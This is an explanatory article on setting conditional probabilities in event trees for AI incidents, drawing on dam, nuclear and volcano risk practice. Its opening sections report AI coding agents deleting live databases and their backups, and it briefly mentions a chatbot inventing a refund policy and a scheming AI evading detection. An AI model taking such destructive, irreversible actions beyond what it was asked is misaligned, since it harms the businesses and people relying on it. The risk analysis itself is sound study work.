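# Setting the conditional probabilities in event trees for AI incidents across severity levels

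## What an event tree for AI incidents is

An event tree is a diagram that starts from one occurrence, such as a burst pipe or a mistaken command, and follows it through a series of questions to its possible outcomes. Each answer has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a route gives the chance of the outcome at its end. The method comes from nuclear and aerospace engineering, and analysts of AI risk have since borrowed it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale application. AI incidents range from a lost afternoon's work to, in the worst scenarios, mass deaths, and nobody has good statistics for most of the branches.

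### A tree with two nodes

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. According to *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026), the agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) encountered a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the data was gone in nine seconds. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest usable copy was three months old, and when Jacobs wrote, PocketOS was rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

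An event tree for incidents of this kind starts from an *initiating event*, here an agent issuing a destructive command against live data. A *node* is a point where one of several things happens next, and this tree has two. At the first, a person or an automatic check either detects the command in time to interrupt it or does not. At the second, the company either contains the loss, which here means getting its records back within two days, or does not. A *path* is a complete sequence of branches from the initiating event to an outcome. The PocketOS incident followed the path "not detected, not contained". A *branch probability* is the probability of one outcome at a node, given everything earlier on that path. The detection check and the backup are *barriers*, safeguards that can stop or limit an incident, and a barrier's branch probability is the chance that it fails when needed.

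Suppose detection fails in 30% of such incidents, and containment then fails 60% of the time. Even when detection works, containment still fails 10% of the time, because part of the data may be gone before anyone interrupts the command. These figures are invented.

| Path | Calculation (invented figures) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Detected, contained | 0.70 × 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Detected, not contained | 0.70 × 0.10 | 0.07 |
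| Not detected, contained | 0.30 × 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Not detected, not contained | 0.30 × 0.60 | 0.18 |

This is the product rule. For an initiating event I followed by branches B₁ and B₂, P(B₁ and B₂ | I) = P(B₁ | I) × P(B₂ | I, B₁), and each further node adds a factor conditional on all the branches before it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Event Tree Analysis*, a page of guidance for safety engineers, recommends checking that the branch probabilities at each node add up to one, and that the path probabilities do too. If the analyst starts from a yearly frequency instead, the path frequencies must add up to that frequency. With 20 initiating events a year (again invented), the worst path would occur 3.6 times a year.

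On the worst path, where detection and containment both fail, the second node takes P(not contained given not detected), which is 0.60. The easiest mistake is to use P(not contained) instead, which is 0.25 (0.07 + 0.18) across all incidents in the table. Multiplying 0.25 by the 0.30 probability that detection fails would give 0.075 for the worst path, less than half the correct 0.18.

PocketOS shows why the two differ. Its backups might have survived many other mishaps, but the undetected command itself destroyed them. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes a similar accident that ended better. While removing duplicate cloud resources for a developer, Anthropic's coding agent wiped 2.5 years of a website's records along with the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the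 data within about a day. That incident took the same branch as PocketOS at the first node and the opposite one at the second. Two cases are too few to estimate a probability, but they show that an expert estimating it has to picture the state in which an undetected deletion leaves the backups, which may be much worse than their state on an ordinary day.

The Ministry of Defence's guidance is slightly inconsistent. It defines each branch as conditional on the earlier answers, but it also says one disadvantage of the technique is that it assumes all events are independent, which can hide failures with a common cause. The product rule holds for dependent events too, as long as each probability is properly conditional on the earlier answers. The weakness appears when analysts fill in the tree with probabilities that don't account for those answers.

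### Fault trees, bowties and Bayesian networks

A *fault tree* works backward from one undesired event, through AND and OR gates, to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Analysts often use a fault tree to estimate the failure probability of a barrier in an event tree. A *bowtie diagram* joins the two trees at one central event, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the central event is humans losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. The barriers before that event include red teaming, and those after it include shutdown protocols.

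In a *Bayesian network*, each uncertain quantity is a variable, and arrows connect the variables that depend directly on one another, so one factor can affect several steps. Severity could be such a variable, with arrows to detection and to containment. Leaving those arrows out would mean assuming that severity directly affects neither. Jackson and colleagues see the explicit dependencies as an advantage, but add that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated numbers for them.

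None of these diagrams helps with a failure that nobody thought of. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can specify most failure modes in advance. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption poorly suits language models, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. A tree for AI incidents is therefore probably incomplete, and its probabilities cover only the paths someone drew.

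### Where severity enters the tree

Severity usually appears at the end of a path, where the analyst records the harm done. This requires *severity levels*, which are bands of harm defined by deaths, money lost or another stated measure. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced a scale for rating entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports. The scale had ten categories of harm, based on a taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now uses thirteen categories, each with five levels, and a language model assigns the ratings. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has published the thresholds of a ten-category version that it gave to a panel of experts. The thresholds for three of those categories are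 below.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
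| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people, up to a societal collapse of privacy |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The top bands are very wide. "Severe" runs from roughly a hundred deaths to a million, so even an analyst who sets a separate branch probability for each level is assuming that one probability works for that whole range. The financial bands also leave a gap that anyone using the scale in a tree would have to close, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5. Mylius does not claim that a given level means the same amount of harm in different categories. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*,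 treat ratings of this kind as ordinal, meaning that the ratings rank incidents but do not measure how much worse one level is than the next. An analyst who wants to calculate expected harm therefore has to put deaths or dollars at the ends of the paths, because an average of level numbers has no clear meaning.

An event tree can also include severity at the start, as *potential severity*, which is the harm an incident would do if nothing stopped it. The same mistaken command has low potential severity if it runs on a test copy of a hospital's patient records and high potential severity if it runs on the real ones. An analyst can often judge potential severity before knowing how the incident ends. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, uses this kind of early judgement to send a few types of incident straight to escalation, before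 anyone has confirmed harm. These include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a developer's loss of control over its system. Most other incidents would get a rating on a five-level scale.

Potential severity and final harm are easy to confuse in incident records. An older CSET scale on the AI Incident Database's site rates an incident "severe" whether a small number of people died or almost died. These outcomes belong on different paths in an event tree, because in the second case a barrier, or luck, prevented the deaths. Definitions of an incident also differ on whether near harm counts. Under the OECD's definition, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes, an AI incident leads to harm, while an event that could plausibly lead to an incident is only an "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database accepts near harm as well as harm, as *Open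 Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes. An analyst who took initiating events from a list that uses the OECD's narrower definition would miss many of the cases in which the barriers worked, and would therefore overestimate how often they fail.

Finally, severity can affect the branch probabilities at the nodes. If s stands for potential severity, the second node of the PocketOS tree becomes P(not contained given not detected and s), and that probability may change with s. A large incident may draw more attention and staff, but it may also overwhelm backups that would cope with a small one. Using the same branch probability at every severity level is the *constant-probability assumption*, and whether the analyst makes it directly affects the expected harm. The probabilities must be conditioned on potential severity rather than final harm, because final harm depends on whether containment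 worked. Among incidents that ended in disaster, the barriers failed almost by definition, so those incidents are poor evidence of how often barriers fail when a dangerous incident begins.

### Who supplies the numbers

Touzet and colleagues observe that the historical data for setting branch probabilities is lacking for AI and that tests close to real conditions are not feasible. That leaves *elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. Incident databases are less useful than their size suggests because, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, a raw count mixes up how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. To estimate harm and exposure, they prefer direct measurement, then proxies, and turn to experts only where no public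 figures support even a rough estimate. They give no estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. Applied to a branch probability, that rule would exclude a panel's estimate if its plausible range ran from 0.5% to 60%.

In *Delphi*, a common form of elicitation, experts answer in rounds, see anonymous summaries of the group's answers and may revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds with 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts spread 100 points over the five severity levels above for each of 24 risks. The researchers caution that the averages summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, a caution that applies to nearly every number in an AI event tree.

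An expert's probability estimate also involves two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is about what will happen. Even if everyone knew that containment fails in exactly 60% of undetected deletions, nobody could say whether the next one would be contained. The branch probability already expresses this uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the probability itself, which might really be 30% or 90%. More evidence can reduce it.

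A single averaged number hides the difference. Imagine two panels, again with invented figures, estimating the chance that an undetected deletion is not contained. On the first, every expert says 60%. On the second, half say 30% and half say 90%, and the analyst has no reason to prefer either half. Both panels average 60%, so they give the same answer for one incident. For two undetected deletions in a row, the first panel implies a 36% chance that neither is contained (0.6 × 0.6). The second implies 45%, the average of 0.3 × 0.3 and 0.9 × 0.9, because whichever estimate is right applies to both incidents. Touzet and colleagues draw on a set of ranked levels of analysis that the risk analyst Paté-Cornell set out in 1996. At the fourth level, the analyst merges both kinds of uncertainty into one curve showing the chance of exceeding each amount of harm. At the fifth, the analyst keeps them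 separate by drawing a family of curves, and the spread between the curves shows how far the experts or data sources disagree.

This epistemic uncertainty probably grows with severity. An engineer who has restored dozens of databases can give a fairly narrow range for a small deletion, but no one has comparable experience of containing an AI incident that threatens a million lives. Separate numbers for each severity level would let the analyst show that difference, but they would also require many more estimates. The two-node tree needs three branch probabilities, one for detection and two for containment. With five levels of potential severity, it needs fifteen. A tree with five yes-or-no questions on every path needs 31, or 155 across the five levels, and a panel will not give careful answers to 155 questions when many concern events that have never happened. Statisticians can reduce the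 number with a *staged tree*, in which the analyst explicitly states which branch probabilities are equal. The constant-probability assumption is one such statement, though analysts can also make that assumption without noticing, by writing a single number on a branch for all severity levels.

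## What follows from holding branch probabilities constant across severity levels

Let q(s) be the probability that an incident of potential severity s escapes, meaning that no barrier prevents the harm. If branch probabilities are constant across severity levels, q(s) has the same value, q, for every s, so an agent's mistaken command is as likely to do its full damage when it threatens a billion dollars as when it threatens a thousand. In the two-node PocketOS tree, an incident escapes on either path that ends in "not contained", which gave q = 0.25 with the invented figures.

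If a tree has the same branch probabilities at every severity level, q is constant. But q can also be constant by coincidence, if detection improves with severity while containment gets worse and the two changes cancel. Changes in the same direction multiply. If an incident has to pass three barriers in a row, and each is 1.5 times as likely to fail in a catastrophic incident as in a minor one, q is about 3.4 times as high for the catastrophic one.

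### The severity mix of escaped incidents

Write p(s) for the share of all incidents that have potential severity s. By Bayes' rule, the share among escaped incidents is

P(s | escaped) = q(s) p(s) / Σₜ q(t) p(t),

where the sum runs over all severity levels t. If q is the same at every level, it cancels, and P(s | escaped) = p(s). The barriers reduce the number of incidents but leave the mix of severities as it was. If 1% of all incidents could become catastrophic, then 1% of those that escape are catastrophic too.

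This makes the assumption testable. If escaped incidents have higher potential severity than the ones the barriers stopped, q is not constant. The test requires judging the potential severity of the stopped incidents, including those that were poorly documented because they ended harmlessly.

### The right count and the wrong harm

Now let L be the loss an incident would cause if it escaped, and suppose for simplicity that a stopped incident costs nothing. The expected loss per incident is E[qL], the average of q times L over all incidents. From the definition of covariance,

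E[qL] = E[q] E[L] + Cov(q, L).

The covariance is positive if incidents with larger potential losses tend to escape more often, and negative if they tend to escape less often. Holding q constant sets it to zero. (It can also be zero when q varies, provided the variation has no overall tendency to rise or fall with the loss.)

The example below uses invented figures for 100 incidents a year at three levels of potential loss. In one model, q rises with severity. The other uses the average q of 0.0254 at every level.

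| Potential loss | Incidents a year | Varying q | Escapes a year, varying q | Expected loss, varying q | Expected loss, constant q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 90 | 0.02 | 1.80 | $1.8 million | $2.3 million |
| $100 million | 9 | 0.06 | 0.54 | $54 million | $22.9 million |
| $10,000 million | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | $2,000 million | $254 million |
| Total | 100 | | 2.54 | about $2,056 million | about $279 million |

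Both models predict 2.54 escapes a year, so checking the constant model against the yearly count would not reveal that it underestimates expected loss by a factor of more than seven. Its expected loss per incident is E[q] E[L], about $2.8 million. This omits the covariance between q and L, which is about $17.8 million, or 86% of the full expected loss.

The error arises because the average q counts every incident equally, and 90% of the incidents are small. Expected loss depends mostly on q at the top level, where there is one incident a year. Weighting each q by the loss at stake gives an average of 0.187. Using that value at every severity level would produce the correct expected loss but predict 18.7 escapes a year instead of 2.54, so no single q gives the correct value for both.

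Analysts can make the same mistake without drawing a tree if they multiply the frequency of escaped incidents by the average severity of all incidents. In the example, the average potential loss is about $110 million across all incidents but about $809 million across escaped ones, so the correct total is 2.54 escapes multiplied by $809 million.

If q instead falls as severity rises, holding it constant overstates the expected loss. With q at 0.20 for the smallest incidents, 0.06 for the middle level and 0.02 for the largest, there are 18.56 escapes a year, nearly all of them small, and the expected loss is $272 million. A constant q of 0.1856 gives the same number of escapes but an expected loss of about $2,040 million. Whether a constant q overstates or understates the loss therefore depends on whether large incidents are easier or harder to stop than small ones.

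### Exceedance ratios and power-law tails

Severity also enters a tree after an escape, when the analyst asks how far the harm will go. An *exceedance ratio* is the probability that harm passes the next severity threshold, given that it has passed the present one. Suppose each threshold is ten times the last and the ratio is always r. The chance of passing k further thresholds is then r multiplied by itself k times. If r = 10^(−a), the chance that the final harm H exceeds some amount h is

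P(H > h) = P(H > h₀) × (h/h₀)^(−a),

where h₀ is the first threshold. This is a *power-law* or *Pareto* tail with exponent a. A ratio of 0.1 corresponds to a = 1, and a ratio of 0.3 to a of about 0.52. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026), a paper on power outages, uses an equivalent fact: the logarithm of a Pareto-distributed loss follows an exponential distribution with rate a. The exponential distribution has no memory. However large the harm has already become, the chance that it grows by another factor of ten stays the same.

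Small disagreements about r compound quickly. If one expert puts r at 0.1 and another at 0.3, they might not think they disagree very much about a single step, but over four steps the second expert's probability is 0.0081, which is 81 times the first's 0.0001.

The value of r also determines which incidents contribute most to expected harm. Each tenfold band involves ten times the harm of the band below and r times the probability, so it contributes 10r times as much. All bands contribute equally at r = 0.1, and at r = 0.3 each contributes three times as much as the one below. If r is constant at 0.1 or more, expected harm is infinite unless the analyst caps the harm, for instance at the world's population or wealth. The choice of cap can then affect the estimate more than any branch probability in the tree.

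A ratio that falls as harm grows implies a thinner tail than a power law, as with the lognormal distribution, a common alternative, at high severities. A rising ratio suggests a threshold beyond which harm is more likely to keep growing, as when a fault spreads from one company to a supplier that thousands of others depend on. With invented ratios of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, the probability over four steps is 0.0025, which is 25 times what it would be if the ratio stayed at 0.1.

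Severity levels often have unequal widths, which complicates the comparison. The middle financial bands of the MIT scale each span a factor of 100, so a ratio of 0.3 per tenfold rise becomes 0.09 per level. The bands for physical harm vary much more in width, so an analyst who used one ratio for every step between them would not be assuming a power law.

A constant exceedance ratio is also a different assumption from a constant branch probability. In the three-level example, a tenth of all incidents threaten at least $100 million, and a tenth of those threaten $10 billion, so both ratios for potential loss are 0.10. If q is constant, the ratios for escaped incidents are also 0.10. With the rising q, they become 0.29 and 0.27, because the barriers stop a larger share of small incidents than of large ones. More generally, if potential loss has a power-law tail with exponent a, and q rises in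 proportion to the loss raised to a power b smaller than a, the tail of actual losses has exponent a − b. This holds only until q approaches 1. If q is constant, b is zero, so actual losses have the same tail exponent as potential losses.

### What AI papers assume about the tail

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large losses would dominate the expected total. They support this with a series of cases, from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a solar company's 2025 lawsuit over false claims in Google's AI search that lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Over roughly the same period, their index of incidents per unit of AI usage fell by about 80%, though they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They do not estimate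 the tail of the loss distribution. The largest losses in their cases grew, but this would happen even if the distribution stayed the same, because the number of incidents was doubling every year and a larger sample usually has a larger maximum.

Cyber insurance claims provide data on real losses in a neighbouring field. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. They measured size by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year, because insured losses exclude amounts below the deductible and above the policy limit. A power law passed their plausibility test, with the probability falling by a factor of five to seven for each tenfold rise in size (an exceedance ratio of about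 0.14 to 0.20). Extrapolating from this, they expect an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data about once in 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion.

Every step of that extrapolation assumes the ratio stays the same well beyond the observed events. A ratio above 0.1 also means that expected size grows without limit unless something stops it, so the cap matters here too. Henderson and colleagues justify the power law partly by analogy with networks, where shared software and supply chains spread damage, and partly by the statistical fit. Passing the test means the data do not rule out a power law, but it provides little evidence about events a hundred times larger.

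*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) fits a power law to losses from hacks of blockchain-based financial services and describes the fit as validated. It reports a p-value below 0.001 on a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve. In the procedure that Henderson and colleagues follow, a p-value under 0.1 counts against a power law, so if this is the usual test, the result is evidence against the fit. Losses are concentrated whether or not the power law fits, with fewer than 50 incidents accounting for about 80% of the total. The value of being able to freeze a system in an emergency therefore depends mainly on how well the freeze works in the largest hacks, and an average success rate over all hacks would reveal little about that.

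Other papers derive heavy tails from theory. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system with a control parameter, such as computing power or autonomy. The system is stable and the loss is zero until the parameter passes a critical value, when the system jumps to a new state and the loss can be very large. The paper concludes that the harm has a Pareto-like tail, but it assumes much of this result. In one version of the model, loss grows as a power of the distance past the threshold, so the tail is Pareto only if the control parameter itself has a suitably heavy tail, and a normally distributed parameter would give a thinner one. The proof is also inconsistent, since it first requires the distance past the threshold to shrink towards zero for very large losses and later uses a formula in which it grows. The paper has no data, so it illustrates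 how a runaway threshold could arise without showing that AI systems have one.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) adds the heavy tail directly. In its toy model of a delivery business, an AI system usually performs better than the process it replaces, but about 2% of the time its result comes from a separate distribution of extreme failures. Experts are meant to estimate the 2% and the heaviness of the tail until real data arrive. In one simulation, replacing all three stages with AI cut the chance of a total cost or delay above 30 units from 0.17 to 0.05, but raised the average of the worst 5% of results from about 50 to about 63. A mixture like this produces a rising exceedance ratio because ordinary results quickly become rare as severity increases, leaving only the extreme failures.

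In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group should write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters should estimate the frequency and loss of each. They start from a compound Poisson process, in which events arrive at random and each brings a loss whose size is independent of how many events occur. Expected loss is then frequency times mean severity. They call this model simplistic and choose it because it is tractable. Their one substantive argument for memoryless arrivals is that a scheming AI system would avoid behaving predictably.

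In this model, q can vary with severity. Each type of catastrophe has its own frequency and mean loss, so more severe types can be more or less likely to escape. Multiplying frequency by mean loss for each type and adding up the products keeps the covariance between types. The product is also correct within a type, provided the mean loss is calculated from catastrophes that actually happen and not from everything that might have become one. The model does need a finite mean loss for each type, and an uncapped tail as heavy as the one in the cyber claims would make that mean infinite.

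Two studies of language-model outputs come closer to measurement, though they measure bad answers rather than harm. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 questions to each of 21 open-weight models and had other language models score the severity of each error from 0 to 4, with human raters checking a sample. If errors became rarer by the same factor at every step up the scale, an exponential curve should fit best. It fitted best for only four models, and a pure power law fitted best for none. Wang also used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models because hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, even though the average slope was nearly the same on both sets. An analyst who estimated the exceedance ratio from small incidents could likewise get the ratio right but apply it to the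 wrong starting frequency.

Estimates of tail shape also need a great deal of data. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured the toxicity of text from four models. With 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to change its tail index by 0.28, where a higher index means a heavier tail. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 1,570 observations in each tail, or more than 31,000 per condition if the tail is the top 5%. The apparent heavy tails also disappeared when Zhou converted the toxicity scores, which run from 0 to 1, to log-odds. Zhou attributes the apparent heaviness to the upper limit on the scores. Part of the change may come from the conversion itself, since log-odds are close to logarithms for small scores, and taking logarithms turns a power-law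 tail into a light one. Under either explanation, whether a tail appears heavy depends on the unit of severity.

### One number or several

This literature offers no basis for choosing a ratio or slope for AI incidents, which is an argument for keeping a tree simple. A single probability requires fewer judgements and avoids false precision. An analyst who has to supply five numbers may write 4%, 5%, 7%, 10% and 15% because a smooth rise looks reasonable, and a reader may then mistake the pattern for knowledge. With a constant q, any difference in risk between two severity levels comes from how often incidents begin and how much harm they could do, which makes the levels easier to compare.

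Analysts can't quickly correct a bad guess at the top level from records either. In the three-level example, ten years would bring ten incidents with a potential loss of $10,000 million. If the true value of q for these is 0.20, there is an 11% chance that none escapes, in which case an analyst relying only on those years would estimate q at zero.

The case for varying q is that barriers may work better or worse in large incidents than in small ones. Large incidents are more visible. A few corrupted records may go unnoticed for months, while a failure that stops hospitals from admitting patients gets attention within minutes, and senior staff and outside specialists soon join the response, so q could fall with severity. But q could also rise, because a large incident may demand more capacity than the barriers have. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on pricing AI services,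 describes how one failure in a shared model could trigger claims on every customer's contract at the same time. A support team that can fix ten accounts a day is a poor barrier against a fault in ten thousand accounts, even if it would handle the same fault in one account well.

Sometimes an incident becomes large because the barriers have failed. One of the four catastrophes in Henderson and colleagues' claims data began with a faulty update from CrowdStrike, whose software protects other companies' computers. Barriers may also be more likely to fail in large malicious incidents, because an attacker planning a major theft has more to gain from disabling the alarms first.

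These arguments apply to particular barriers, so it makes more sense to judge each node separately than to judge q as a whole. A confirmation prompt that appears before every deletion probably works about as often for a small database as for a large one, unless the person reading it takes more care when more is at stake. Success in restoring from backups is more likely to depend on scale. Using one probability for all severity levels is reasonable where nobody can name a mechanism linking severity to failure, or where the tree covers a narrow range of harm. It is much harder to defend for a tree that runs from a $10,000 loss to a trillion-dollar one, because even a modest covariance can then dominate the result.

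### Ways to let the probability vary

The simplest alternative is a table with a separate probability for each severity level, such as the 0.02, 0.06 and 0.20 above. It can represent any pattern, including a q that falls at first because larger incidents attract help, then rises when incidents overwhelm that help, but it requires more judgements. When some records exist, partial pooling can reduce the noise by using data from other levels to inform the estimates for levels with little data.

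A second approach uses a curve with two parameters. The odds of escape are q/(1 − q), and the model makes their logarithm a straight line in the logarithm of the potential loss:

ln[q/(1 − q)] = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(L).

The slope β₁ is the change in the log-odds when the potential loss rises tenfold. A slope of zero is the constant-probability assumption, so an analyst can state that assumption explicitly and see how the results change with other slopes. Working in log-odds also keeps q between 0 and 1, which a straight line in q would not do.

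Suppose an expert will judge only the two ends of the invented example, 0.02 at $1 million and 0.20 at $10,000 million. With L in millions of dollars, the intercept is about −3.89 and the slope about 0.63, so each tenfold rise in potential loss multiplies the odds of escape by about 1.87. The curve gives 0.067 for the middle level, close to the 0.06 in the table. It also gives about 0.32 for a loss of $100,000 million, a level nobody judged. Extending the line that far is as much an assumption as holding q constant, and a single slope can't represent a probability that falls and then rises. Dam engineers use similar curves to relate the chance of failure to the load on a structure.

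The analyst can also split the tree by potential severity before the node in question. If every branch then has the same nodes, a table of probabilities by severity would give the same information. Splitting is worth the extra work when large incidents involve different barriers from small ones. The nodes after a small deletion might concern backups, while those after a fault in a model that thousands of companies share might concern whether its developer can withdraw it and whether customers can operate without it.

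*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which deals with insurance for AI agents, makes a split of this kind. It calculates ordinary claims as the number of customers times the expected claim per customer. It then adds a separate term for a failure that affects all customers at once, equal to the probability of the failure times the number of customers times the expected loss for each. The paper's figures are illustrative, but the formula keeps the probability of a systemic failure separate from the rate of everyday claims. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides a domain such as cyberattacks into scenarios and builds a separate model for each. A constant probability within a scenario causes little error if the scenario covers only a narrow range of harm, but the covariance problem returns if it covers everything from a brief outage to the collapse of a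 power grid.

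## How dam, nuclear and volcano analysts set branch probabilities

Dam engineers, nuclear safety analysts and volcanologists used event trees long before anyone applied them to AI incidents. In all three fields, some branch probabilities change with the size of the event and others stay fixed, and analysts can usually identify the mechanism that causes the difference.

### Dams

A dam's event tree usually starts with a *load*, such as a flood that raises the reservoir to a certain level or an earthquake of a certain strength. The next nodes cover the dam's response, and the last ones cover the consequences. The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Event Trees* (2019), a chapter of guidance on dam and levee safety, tells analysts to divide the range of loads into intervals and re-estimate the probability of each load-dependent branch for every interval.

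A *fragility curve* plots the probability of failure against the load. The bureau prefers the term "system response curve" to avoid calling a dam fragile. Engineers estimate a few points on the curve from calculations, records or expert judgement, and interpolate between them. They need extra points wherever the dam's behaviour changes, such as near the level where water starts to flow over the top.

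The chapter's example tree has two flood intervals and two ways for the dam to fail. Each path ends in either lower exposure, with 60% probability, or higher exposure, with 40%, so each cell below shows two losses.

| | Flood interval 1 | Flood interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the interval | 90% | 10% |
| Failure mode 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Failure mode 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dam holds | 99.7% | 99.2% |
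| Loss after failure mode 1 | 5 or 12 | 8 or 20 |
| Loss after failure mode 2 | 10 or 25 | 20 or 30 |
| Loss if the dam holds | 0 | 2 or 3 |

The path with the larger flood, failure mode 1 and higher exposure has a probability of 0.10 × 0.005 × 0.40 = 0.0002 and a loss of 20, so it adds 0.004 to the expected loss. The expected loss across all paths is about 0.280. About 85% of this comes from larger floods in which the dam holds, because those floods still do some damage. A tree for AI incidents that recorded harm only after a barrier failed would leave out these kinds of losses.

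The failure probabilities and the losses rise with the size of the flood, but the exposure split stays the same because it depends on things like the season and the time of day, which a flood does not influence. If the worst floods always came in the camping season, the split would have to vary too. Holding the failure probabilities at their average values of 0.23% and 0.12% in both intervals would lower the expected loss from dam failures by only about 7% here, since a failure in the larger flood causes less than twice the loss of one in the smaller flood.

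For a single failure mode, analysts often draw a longer tree. The bureau's example for internal erosion, in which seeping water carries soil out of an embankment, has nodes for a flaw in the embankment, the start of erosion, its continuation, its progression, a failed intervention and a breach. Whether the flaw exists does not depend on the height of the next flood, so analysts can use the same probability for every load. The probability that erosion starts rises with water pressure. The intervention node resembles containment in the PocketOS tree, and its probability could also depend on the load, for example if flooding on the access road keeps the repair crew away.

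When these probabilities are uncertain, analysts also need to keep them consistent with each other. In another Bureau of Reclamation example, the probability of failure lies between 0.001 and 0.01 for floods of a size expected once in 10 to 100 years, and between 0.003 and 0.03 for larger ones. A simulation that draws the two values independently will sometimes give the smaller flood the higher probability of failure, which is physically impossible. One remedy is to draw a single percentile and apply it to both ranges. The 60th percentile, for example, gives about 0.006 and 0.02. The bureau warns that this may link the two values too closely and so misstate the uncertainty.

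### Nuclear plants

The later branches in an event tree for a reactor accident depend less on the size of the initiating event than on the plant's condition afterward. The main example is NUREG-1150, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study of severe accident risks at five US plants. Its analysts estimated how often accidents would damage the reactor core, how each accident would then progress, how radioactive material would move through the plant, and how it would affect people outside.

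Too many sequences of failures can damage a reactor core for analysts to follow each one to the end, so they grouped the sequences into *plant damage states*, each covering accidents that leave the plant in a similar condition. One state might have the coolant system still at high pressure with no electric power, and another might have low pressure and working sprays in the containment building. The accident-progression tree starts from one of these states. Pressure matters because molten fuel that breaks out of a high-pressure vessel can spray into the containment and quickly heat its atmosphere, while fuel from a low-pressure vessel is much less likely to do so. The probability that the containment fails early is therefore conditional on the pressure, and two accidents with different causes can share that probability if they reach the same state.

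The study's appendix on the Surry plant in Virginia also shows experts building small trees of their own. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of figures, all three experts used the same tree to judge how badly a single coolant pump might leak. For leaks from all three pumps together, Expert A worked through a separate tree in at least two parts. This makes sense because a power loss can stop cooling to all the pump seals at once. Suppose each seal has a 20% chance of failing (an invented figure). The chance that all three fail is 0.8% if the failures are independent, but it could be as high as 20% if the same conditions decide all of them.

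### Volcanoes

Volcanologists include eruption size as a node in the event tree. Newhall and Hoblitt (2002), in *Constructing event trees for volcanic crises*, set out nine nodes: unrest, a rise of magma, an eruption, its explosive size, the hazards it produces, the direction they take, how far they reach, whether a particular person is there, and whether that person dies. The first three nodes come before size, so their probabilities are not conditional on it, but the probabilities at most of the later nodes are.

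The volcanic explosivity index (VEI) measures eruption size on a scale from 0, for a non-explosive eruption, to 8. The estimates of how often eruptions of each size produce each hazard come from worldwide records from 1900 onward. A pyroclastic flow is a fast, very hot current of gas and rock.

| VEI | Eruptions | Pyroclastic flow | Lava flow | Mudflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
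| 1–2 | 2,049 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 329 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 4 or more | 62 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The chance of a pyroclastic flow rises steadily with eruption size, but the chance of a lava flow falls, rises and falls again. A curve with a single log-odds slope would fit the pyroclastic flow probabilities acceptably but miss the pattern in the lava flow probabilities.

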